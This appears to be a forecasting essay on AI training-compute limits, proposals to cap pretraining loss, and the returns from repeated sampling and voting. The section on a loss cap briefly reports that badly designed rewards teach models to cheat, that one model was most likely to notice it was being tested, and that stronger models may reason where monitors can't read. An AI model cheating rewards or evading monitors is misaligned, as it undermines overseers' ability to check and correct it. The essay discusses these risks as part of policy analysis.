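| Money (cost of the system) | $30 billion, clear | $200 billion, slows | $370 billion, slows | $1.1 trillion, stops | $7 trillion, stops | $45 trillion, stops |
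| Natural data (trillions of tokens) | 180–630, clear | 580–2,000, slows | 900–3,100, slows | 1,800–6,300, stops | 5,800–20,000, stops | 18,000–63,000, stops |
| Data exchange between chips | Clear | Clear | Clear if sparse | Slows | Slows | Stops if batches stay small |
| Serving (growth in parameters) | 3×, clear | 10×, slows | 16×, slows | 32×, slows | 100×, slows | 316×, slows |

No supply limit would prevent a training run of 1e28 FLOP. Colossus 2 could almost complete one in 180 days, so a developer would mainly have to take chips away from customers and experiments. At 1e29 FLOP, the limit is the time needed to build the system. The run needs 16 million H100-equivalents by early 2029, but Meta's Hyperion, the largest site in Epoch AI's June 2026 list of plans, should have 3.7 million in January 2028. A developer would have to order most of the system almost immediately.

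Money is the limiting factor at both 2.4e29 and 1e30 FLOP. At 1e30 FLOP, the system would cost one and a half times what the four largest spenders expect to invest in 2026. At 1e31 FLOP, power, chips and money all fall far short.

### How close the limits are in early 2030

The same figures give the largest run that each limit would allow one leading developer by early 2030. The money row starts from Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its low end assumes that revenue grows 1.5-fold a year and the developer rents its chips, and its high end assumes that revenue doubles each year and the developer owns them.

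| Limit | What the developer could have | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 8 to 13 GW | 2e29 to 3.4e29 FLOP |
| Chips | 33 to 45 million H100-equivalents | 2e29 to 2.8e29 |
| Money | $140 to 330 billion a year for compute | 8e28 to 4e29 |
| Natural data | 170 trillion filtered tokens, repeated | About 3e29 |
| Data exchange | H100-era links and a sparse model | About 2.8e29 |

All five ranges lie close to the fifth threefold generation. This is partly coincidence and partly a result of the assumptions, since the chip and money rows are both based on the final run using a third of the developer's computing power. But the ranges overlap so much that removing one limit would not help for long.

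The overlap also explains why experts disagree about which limit will bind first. In 2024, Epoch AI ranked power as the tightest limit, followed by chips. Patel expects chips and memory to bind first, and *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his views, quotes him as saying "scaling power in the US will not be a problem". Money has the widest range, so better information about revenue would improve the forecast more than better information about turbines.

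### What a plain minimum misses

A forecast that assumes AI compute can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing input can be far too low. A web page from Stanford lists yearly growth rates for chip production (45%), networking (35%), memory bandwidth (28%) and energy capacity (15%), then takes the lowest as the growth rate of usable AI compute. But the world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, because AI used a growing share of the energy and newer chips did more work with each joule.

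The limits share causes, so a forecast can't treat them as independent. Suppose a run has a 70% chance each of getting enough power, enough chips and enough money. The chance of getting all three would be 34% if they were independent, and 70% if they always succeeded or failed together.

The second case is probably closer to the truth, because money buys both chips and power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's expansion, which was announced when the company's revenue was under $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion pays for Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the chips, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. Both parts of the debt depend on Anthropic paying its rent, so a collapse in its revenue would put the chips and the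 data centres at risk together.

Developers can also trade one limit against another. Suppose a developer needs 9 GW for the fifth threefold generation but has only 5 GW. Extending the run from 180 days to 8.6 months cuts the power needed to about 6 GW, and switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic cuts it further to 3 GW. The run then fits within the available power, but the model is released almost three months later.

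Similarly, a developer can make up for a shortage of text by training a larger model. In Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a 2031 model has one fifteenth of the text it ideally needs. Nesov splits the shortfall evenly between repeating the text about four times and making the model about four times larger than it would otherwise be. But the larger model is harder to serve, so this trade eases the limit on text and tightens another limit in the table.

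Most of these trades work only once, but their combined effect is large. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, a developer could train for 2.3 times as long, double its speed with 8-bit arithmetic if it isn't already using it, and devote five times the share of its chips to the run. That would multiply training compute by 23 without any more chips, which is almost enough for three generations that each triple compute. Fast growth over the next two years would therefore be weak evidence that the supply of chips and power can sustain it.

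Finally, most limits slow growth without ending it. If spending on chips stopped rising, developers would still buy better chips each year. Epoch AI makes this point in its May 2026 analysis. It predicts that computing power will grow more slowly around the end of the decade, but sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. In the table, "stops" means that a run isn't possible by a given date, and many of those runs become possible later.

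### How much slower growth would delay each endpoint

The table applies three growth rates to each endpoint, counting from September 2026.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Five threefold generations | Five tenfold generations |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3.4 years (early 2030) | 7.2 years (late 2033) |
| 2.5× | 6 years (autumn 2032) | 12.6 years (spring 2039) |
| 1.4× | 16 years (early 2043) | 34 years (late 2060) |

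Fivefold growth is the trend since 2020. The middle rate would apply if training compute grew only as fast as the performance of leading AI supercomputers, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found doubled every nine months. The lowest rate is the improvement in chip performance per dollar, which would continue even if spending stopped rising.

Growth will probably slow in stages, and a common mistake is to apply one growth rate to the whole forecast. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, but runs may stop getting longer in 2027. The leading developers can then keep raising their share of the world's chips for a few years, until lithography limits how many chips can be made.

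On a plausible path, training compute grows fourfold a year until the end of 2028, 2.5-fold a year in 2029 and 2030, and 1.7-fold a year after that. It would reach 2.4e28 FLOP at the end of 2028 and 1.5e29 at the end of 2030. Compared with the trend, this slowdown would delay the fifth threefold generation by less than two years, to late 2031, and the fifth tenfold generation by almost ten years, to 2043.

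### The main published forecasts

In a 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow in 2030. The ranges were 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP for power, 1e29 to 5e30 for chips, 6e28 to 2e32 for data and 3e30 to 1e32 for communication delays between chips. Epoch concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP, the size that growth of fourfold a year would produce by 2030, was likely to be feasible, but left open whether anyone would pay for it.

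A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, started from the trends and examined whether anything would break them. It found no single convincing obstacle before 2030 and predicted models with 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. Grok 4 used about 5e26 FLOP, so this implies roughly 5e29 FLOP, twice the compute of the fifth generation if each generation uses three times as much as the last.

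Two of its own growth rates are hard to reconcile over that period. It puts growth at four- to fivefold a year for training compute and 2.3-fold for installed computing power, with one run starting at about 2.5% of the world's capacity. At 4.5-fold growth and a constant run length, that share would reach about 70% after five years. Lengthening runs from two months to 8.6 would lower it to about 17%, which is still most of the computing power a dominant developer would have. The prediction isn't impossible, but meeting it would leave almost no room to lengthen runs or increase their share of capacity any further.

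Epoch AI's later work is more cautious. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* applies the slowdown mainly to a developer's total stock of chips. Training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of that stock. The May 2026 analysis estimates that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's threefold. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's computing power, continued fourfold growth would require AI investment to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would pass $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world output.

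Nesov's 2025 forecast, *Slowdown After 2028*, is based on funding. It projects that training compute will rise about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If compute then grows 1.4-fold a year, as Nesov expected once funding levelled off, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. At the commenter's rate of 1.56-fold a year, it would take until about 2045.

His 2026 revision, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, forecasts pretraining runs of 1.3e27 FLOP in 2026, 2e28 in 2028 and 2.2e29 in 2031. The 2028 figure is less than half the earlier essay's 5e28, but the 2031 figure is higher than that essay's growth rates would give. In the revision, compute grows 3.9-fold a year until 2028 and 2.2-fold a year from then to 2031, so five threefold generations take about five years.

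Nesov also estimates that the 2028 model might improve on Anthropic's Mythos 5 by as much as Mythos 5 improved on the company's smaller Sonnet 4.5. The step to 2031 would be about a third smaller, because compute would grow by a smaller factor, sparsity would bring no further gain, and the shortage of text would be worse. These comparisons rest on guesses about undisclosed details of each model's compute, so they are much less reliable than the compute forecast.

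Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic deals that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But The Information reports the view that capital has become the main bottleneck, and cites a possible bill of nearly $7 trillion by 2030. Both can be right, because the lenders who provided $50 billion for one expansion have not yet had to provide $370 billion for one training system.

The staged path above gives nearly the same figures as Nesov's revision. Both rely heavily on estimates from Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent sources.

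### Earlier predictions that scaling was ending

People use "hitting a wall" to mean several things, which Epoch AI separates. The scaling law might break down, so that extra compute no longer lowers the loss as expected. The law might hold while benchmark scores improve less than expected. Or both might meet expectations while money, power and data become harder to get. Earlier predictions were most accurate about the last of these.

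Sceptics argued in mid-2024 that a scaling law predicts only how well a model guesses the next word, and that no law guarantees new abilities. They thought developers had nearly run out of good training data and were under commercial pressure to make models smaller. In their view, scaling might continue for a couple more orders of magnitude, or it might already be over. They compared scaling with the growth of processor clock speeds and airliner speeds, which stopped when further gains were no longer worth the cost.

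Training compute has since grown about 50-fold from GPT-4 to Astra, so scaling was not over, but the estimate of a couple of orders of magnitude could still prove right. The sceptics correctly predicted that smaller models would dominate for a time. They also suggested that programming might suit training on a model's own attempts, a method that is now a large part of frontier training. Their claim that ability was no longer the main barrier to adoption now looks wrong, since Epoch AI links the 2026 surge in demand to coding and other long tasks that models carry out with tools.

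*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* summarises press reports from late 2024, in which anonymous employees described the next models at three companies. OpenAI's Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but its final improvement over GPT-4 was far smaller than GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3. Google's next Gemini had also disappointed, and Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that "there is no wall", while Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had left, said the age of scaling had given way to one of discovery.

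OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI found that it scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on a set of difficult science questions and 26% higher on a set of mathematics problems. Based on the recent trend, a tenfold increase in compute would have produced gains of 14% and 19%, so GPT-4.5 improved roughly as much as scaling predicted. A tenfold increase was unlikely to feel as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used around 100 times the compute. The reports were right that the companies would shift their effort to post-training, but anyone who took them to mean that larger pretraining runs had stopped working was mistaken, as OpenAI's loss data from 2026 show.

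The forum post *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* assumed that developers could not train efficiently across several data centres. A commenter objected that Google had already done so with Gemini. OpenAI later did the same with GPT-4.5. Forecasts of AI scaling have often been wrong when they assumed that engineers would fail to get round a known obstacle.

Optimistic extrapolations have missed too. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4, a run in September 2026 would have used about 2.6e27 FLOP, but Astra used perhaps 1e27. The difference is within the uncertainty of the estimates, though it points toward slower growth.

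### A forecast and what would change it

These probabilities are rough judgements. The fifth threefold generation has perhaps a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 65% chance by the end of 2032. If it misses those dates, it will most likely arrive later, though tight regulation or a loss of investor confidence could also halt the growth. A training run of 1e32 FLOP by the end of 2035 seems very unlikely, at perhaps 2%, and would probably require AI to have transformed the economy first.

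Estimates of training compute will be slow to show whether it is growing fivefold or 2.5-fold a year. By September 2027, a run would use 5e27 FLOP at the faster rate and 2.5e27 at the slower one. The estimates are uncertain by a factor of three, so this twofold difference would be too small to detect. The difference would reach fourfold by September 2028. Until then, the inputs are more informative.

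| Measurement | Latest value | Sign of faster growth | Sign of slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single site | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | Over 5 million in early 2028 | Under 3 million in early 2028 |
| Growth in computing power added each year | 2.5× | 3× or more in 2027 | Under 2× in 2027 |
| Leading developer's revenue | 47% growth in a quarter | More than doubles in 2027 | Grows less than 1.5× in 2027 |
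| Largest training run | About 1e27 FLOP | Over 2.5e28 by September 2028 | Under 6e27 by September 2028 |

Plans for single sites already fall short of the trend. A doubling every seven months would bring the record to about 5 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, compared with the 3.7 million planned at Hyperion. Two other sites on Epoch AI's list, Google's Goodnight and QTS Cedar Rapids, are due to open or expand in late 2027, and delays there would be an early warning.

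Chip shipment figures come out quarterly, so they are the quickest check. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. One supplier's figure for one quarter can reflect a change of chip model, so a full year of shipments across all suppliers is a better test.

Interest rates on AI debt may react before construction does. In the Anthropic deal, lenders accepted 5.75% on the largest part of the Broadcom-guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on the debt Broadcom did not guarantee. A much wider gap in later deals would suggest that investors doubt the developers' revenue.

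Larger models also need suitable server racks. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* predicts that until 2028 or 2029, Nvidia's systems will remain behind Google's TPUs for serving models with tens of trillions of parameters. If Nvidia's racks are delayed further, developers without access to TPUs would have less reason to train models that large.

The most valuable evidence would be a published prediction of the training loss for a 1e28 FLOP run, made before training and compared with the result. A clear miss would lower the forecast even if every site opened on time. Public tests of training on repeated text at frontier scale would help almost as much, because the limit of about 3e29 FLOP for natural data is extrapolated from very small models.

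## Estimating progress after training runs stop growing

Training runs could stop growing because no developer can get the chips, power or money for a larger one, or because developers agree to cap their size. A shortage would develop gradually and would also limit the computing power available for experiments. An agreement could stop the largest runs within months while companies kept buying chips. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 7% of OpenAI's computing power, so a cap on the size of runs would leave most of the company's computing power for experiments, reinforcement learning and customers.

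An agreement to limit training became a realistic possibility in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits on training, and eight days later Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next large run. OpenAI's Sam Altman also hopes the field can agree on common limits, according to a quote in the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. No such limit is in force yet.

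### A cap on pretraining loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not to exceed it until they reach a concrete safety milestone. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes his example of a milestone in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. The example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and Pachocki expects it to work less well as models improve. Further limits would follow the first.

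He did not name a level, but a first limit might well be near 0.68 to 0.70, where he expects the next transformative abilities. OpenAI's best unreleased model had already reached 0.732 in November. The company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, or in about a year and a half at the slower rate of earlier years. Either way, the cap would take effect well before a shortage of chips or power stopped the fifth threefold generation.

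Kaplan replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. The first is that it does not capture reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply, gives his figures. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 149 for o3. A limit set between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3.

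Developers could also game the limit. They can make the loss look worse without harming the finished model by changing the last phase of pretraining or adding a training objective. They would lose almost nothing by doing this, since customers don't pay for low loss. By contrast, to make a model look weaker on the ECI, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

Third, Kaplan objects that a cap would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. A badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat, and Anthropic uses thousands of training environments. In Anthropic's automated audits, misaligned behaviour fell as the base model got larger, from a score of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is thin because it covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely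 to notice it was being tested. Kaplan accepts that stronger base models may do more of their reasoning where monitors can't read it. He would keep loss as an early warning and also track capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and the share of research that AI does.

Some practical problems look solvable, such as the difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's tokenizers that Davidmanheim points out. Deciding what counts as gaming would be harder. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but might struggle to judge a company that had a good reason to stop training on next-token prediction.

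### Waiting periods and Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside each company, and would also slow frontier AI development. One measure is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much stronger new model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

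Anthropic also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used the chips for post-training anyway, which outsiders can't easily check. At fivefold growth a year, training compute grows about 20% in six weeks, so the delay alone hardly changes the forecast.

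The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modelled these measures, and Lifland (2026) reports the results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the rest of the research would continue. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Researchers would lose little during the wait because they could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. All these estimates depend on one uncertain model of how AI speeds up research.

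### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

A cap on loss would rule out much of the progress that comes from pretraining, so its effect depends on how fast models improve without any. Ivanov's study of 19 open-weight models, which put about half of their progress outside pretraining, gives an estimate. He used every reasoning model that had both an ECI score and an available base model, except one that was too large for his machine. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to a trillion parameters. His formula was a straight line:

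ECI score = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain in score at a fixed loss, is 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. The open-weight frontier gained 13.3 points a year, so c is 52% of that gain (interval 35% to 75%). Restricting the data, for example to one developer's models, sometimes changed the estimate substantially, but 52% stayed within the error bars each time.

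Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models, which he thinks it may not. Progress could be faster than his result implies, because post-training and longer reasoning would be the only ways left to improve under a cap, so developers would put more effort into them than they did in his data. It could also be slower, because open-weight developers can learn from the outputs of stronger closed models, while the leaders would have no stronger models to learn from.

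The closed models that Kaplan describes improved faster than Ivanov's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months apart, had the same loss, but the score rose from 130 to 140.5, or about 16 points a year. Between June and August 2026, Anthropic's score rose by 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, while its loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248. Kaplan was making an argument when he chose his examples, and two months is too short to establish a trend. Still, the examples suggest that 52% may be too low for the leading companies.

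Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, midway through the years when OpenAI's loss barely changed. It warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's base models into an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. Such a system could find ways to build stronger models despite the cap. They give little evidence for this, and it depends on reinforcement learning continuing to improve models as quickly as it has over the last two years. Some of that speed came from starting with little reinforcement learning compute. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that share many times over, but one that uses half can only double it within the same total.

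### Algorithmic efficiency and scale

Algorithmic efficiency measures how far improved methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance. If this year's methods match last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Epoch AI estimates that this happens in a typical year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so effective compute has been growing about 15-fold.

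Better methods can apparently keep a developer at the frontier without record-sized runs. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP each, under a tenth of Astra's estimated compute, and many took far less. Kaplan adds that a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 1e26 FLOP in a single run. He still calls compute possibly the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A small final run can therefore depend on a lot of computation elsewhere in the company.

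Many improvements in methods also work better in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The innovations the team tested in small models accounted for less than a factor of ten, but the team could explain a factor of about 6,900 once it allowed some gains to grow with scale. Most of that came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, whose advantage widens as compute grows.

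Efficiency gains from algorithms that work better at larger scales shrink if compute stops growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might be 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 1e20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 1e25. A company that discovered the design in a small run and measured it in a large one would credit the whole fourfold gain to its researchers, although most of it came from the extra compute.

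Davidson corrects for this by testing the new methods at the old scale. Suppose a 2025 model took 1e25 FLOP and its 2026 successor took 3e25, and that matching the successor with the 2025 methods would have taken 1e26. The usual calculation gives a gain of 3.3 times. Now suppose the company also trains a model with the 2026 methods on 1e25 FLOP, and the 2025 methods would need 2.5e25 to match it. The gain at constant compute is then 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that companies compare methods every few months, which would keep the error small, and he asks them to publish the data.

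That correction applies only to a short period without growth. After several years at one scale, researchers might run out of improvements that help at that size and have no larger runs in which to find new ones. Anthropic's methods evidently kept improving in runs below 1e26 FLOP, which is some evidence against an early slowdown.

### Advances that pile up behind a cap

Under a cap on loss, developers could keep improving their pretraining methods but could not use all of the improvements. Larsen and colleagues call the unused advances an overhang. Rivals could steal them, and a company that left the agreement could catch up very quickly.

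The overhang could be large. If each year methods became three times as efficient and the supply of chips grew 2.6-fold, then after a two-year cap a developer could train a model with about 60 times the effective compute of its last one. Two years of uncapped growth at recent rates would have multiplied effective compute by 225. Measured in orders of magnitude, one training run could make up about three quarters of the missed growth. A shortage of chips would not create the same overhang, because developers would use each better method as soon as they had it.

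Larsen and colleagues still support the cap. They argue that the delay is worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good, and that developers might lift the cap slowly or never. They would prefer a version that also restricts research into better pretraining methods.

### Research done by AI

AI systems that do research could make up for some of the lost compute. METR's November 2026 assessment found that AI-assisted progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed without faster growth in compute. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, that extra research labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster too. He finds it more plausible that compute would limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, but the assessment doesn't test that.

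It also doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing, because Anthropic's compute was still growing throughout. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

### A worked estimate

The estimate starts with the frontier's recent trend, which Ivanov cites from Epoch AI as 16.6 ECI points a year. If 52% of that came from outside pretraining, as in his open-weight models, post-training contributed 8.6 points and pretraining 8.0. The pretraining part then has to be divided between fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. Because the two multiply, their shares follow their logarithms:

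compute's share = ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 0.59

Compute therefore contributed 4.7 points and algorithms 3.3. The last step is to set compute's contribution to zero and subtract the part of the algorithmic and post-training gains that depended on compute growth. In Davidson's yearly example, algorithms lose about a quarter of their gain (ln 2.5 / ln 3.3 = 0.76). In his mixture-of-experts example, they lose 93%. Nobody has published a figure for post-training, so the last two rows assume that half of its gains came from using more compute.

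The final column adds the effect of AI-assisted research. If Anthropic's total had doubled from 16.6 to 33.2 points while compute still contributed 4.7, the contribution from everything else would have grown 2.4-fold, from 11.9 to 28.5 points. The column applies that multiplier to algorithms and post-training.

| ECI points a year | Compute | Algorithms | Post-training | Total | Total with AI-assisted research |
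|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute keeps growing | 4.7 | 3.3 | 8.6 | 16.6 | 33 |
| Compute stops, nothing else changes | 0 | 3.3 | 8.6 | 11.9 | 29 |
| Algorithms lose a quarter | 0 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 11.1 | 27 |
| Algorithms lose a quarter, post-training half | 0 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 16 |
| Algorithms lose 93%, post-training half | 0 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 11 |

The third row applies if only pretraining compute is capped, since reinforcement learning could still grow, and it leaves about two thirds of the trend. The fourth applies if total training compute stops growing, including reinforcement learning, and leaves about 40%. The fifth looks too pessimistic given Anthropic's progress with small runs. Ivanov's interval adds more uncertainty, moving the total in the second row anywhere from 10 to 14 points.

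A developer with fixed compute can still lower its loss by improving its pretraining methods. Ivanov held loss constant, which excludes those improvements as well as larger runs. Using his 52% to estimate progress after compute stops growing is therefore a mistake, though a common one. If a shortage slowed training compute growth to 1.7-fold a year, compute would still contribute about 1.5 points, so it is also a common mistake to assume that a shortage would set the compute column to zero.

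The final column is the least certain, and it applies better to an agreement that caps training runs than to a shortage. Under a cap, companies could move chips to experiments, and AI researchers would have plenty of computing power. In a shortage, experiments and training runs would both grow more slowly, so the 2.4-fold speed-up would be harder to keep.

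## What a group of models can replace and what it cannot

If training runs stop growing, developers can still use more compute to run the models they have, for example by having a coordinated group of model instances attempt the same task, divide it or check one another's work. Parameter count grows with roughly the square root of training compute, so a model that takes ten times as much compute to run takes about a hundred times as much to train, which is two tenfold generations. If ten attempts by the smaller model match one by the larger model, the group has replaced those two generations, but only for that kind of task.

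### Independent attempts and the verifier

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a small model succeeds on 5% of attempts, and a large one succeeds on 30% but costs ten times as much per attempt. For the price of one attempt with the large model, the small model can make ten, which gives a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^10). Seven attempts would be enough to match the large model.

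The group achieves the 40% only if a verifier, such as a proof checker, can pick out the right answer. Choosing one of the ten answers at random brings the group back to 5%. Voting hardly helps. Even if no two wrong answers matched, so that two votes were enough for the right answer to win, the vote would be right just 12% of the time.

Many verifiers make mistakes. If this one accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones, and the group submits the first answer that passes, ten attempts give a right answer 27% of the time and a wrong one 52% of the time. The large model again does better. Unlimited attempts would raise the chance of a right answer only to 34%, because each attempt is almost twice as likely to produce a wrong answer that passes (9.5%) as a right one (5%).

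Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks. They used each set's ordinary tests as the verifier and much more thorough tests to check which programs worked. Weaker models more often wrote wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests, so some of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. The models are old, but for any pair of models, if the strong model's accuracy on one attempt exceeds the weak model's accuracy among answers that pass the verifier, more attempts by the weak model cannot close the gap.

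### Why benchmark averages mislead

A common error is to put a model's average score into the formula. An average of 5% could mean a 5% chance on every problem, or a 20% chance on a quarter of the problems and no chance on the rest. In the second case, ten attempts per problem solve only 22% of the problems, and the large model does better even with a perfect verifier. Bay and Yearick prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) that using an average in the formula always gives an upper bound.

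The formula's error can be large. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. The model fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each. The formula predicts 58% for five attempts, but the model reached only 30%, and it needed 250 attempts to reach 56%. The 56% result still beat the best single-attempt system of the time, which fixed 43%.

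### Fitted laws for repeated sampling

Brown and colleagues also fitted a law for coverage, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves:

coverage ≈ exp(−a × k^−b)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between models and benchmarks. On any single problem, the failure rate should fall exponentially with k, which is much faster than the law predicts for a whole benchmark. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that it does, and traced the slower overall rise in coverage to the hardest problems. Each benchmark has some problems that the model solves only once in thousands of attempts. If the number of such problems follows a power law as the success rate approaches zero, the shortfall in coverage follows a power law in k.

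The last problems therefore take far more attempts to solve. Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is ten times as many when b is 0.3. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that coverage can also rise faster than any power law if very few problems have success rates near zero. This is a reason to measure each problem's success rate before running thousands of attempts. A forecast of usable results also needs the chance that the verifier selects a right answer, which *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) adds as a separate term.

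A larger model can be the better choice even with a good verifier. Brown and colleagues found that, at equal inference compute, Llama 3 70B was almost always better than the 8B version at competitive programming, although the 8B version covered more problems on three mathematics benchmarks.

At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, put training compute C and the number of attempts k into one law for the success rate Q:

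log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C × log k

Because of the last term, the gain from more attempts for a given model depends on β + δ log C. The fitted curves get steeper as C grows, so a model with more training gains more from each doubling of attempts. The law predicted results for larger models and more attempts than those used to fit it, with an average relative error of about 8%.

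If this holds at the frontier, groups and larger models are partly complements, and once training stopped growing, the return on extra attempts would stop improving too. But whether it holds is very uncertain. The largest of these models took about 4e22 FLOP to train, roughly 25,000 times less than GPT-6 Astra, the test was a single set of programming tasks, and none of the models had any post-training. Post-training tends to concentrate a model's answers on its most likely one, which could reduce the gain from extra attempts.

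### When a vote settles on the wrong answer

Voting needs no verifier. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter is independently right 60% of the time. A majority of nine voters is then right 73% of the time, and a larger group gets closer to 100%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further.

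When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes, as long as the wrong votes are spread across different answers. More attempts make the model's most common answer more likely to win, even when that answer is wrong.

Bay and Yearick measured this on 500 mathematics problems, using 256 attempts at each by a small Llama model. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45%, with nearly all of the gain coming within the first 64 attempts. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, so the model produced many right answers that were not selected by voting. The right answer won an outright majority on only about 20% of problems. In the other cases where voting succeeded, the right answer won because the wrong attempts were split among different answers.

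Brown and colleagues saw the same plateau with many more attempts. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy with voting or a learned scoring model rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%.

### How shared training makes errors correlate

Using different models should help, since one model's favourite mistake need not be another's. But developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, and the models often fail on the same questions. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that n voters are worth when their errors have an average correlation ρ:

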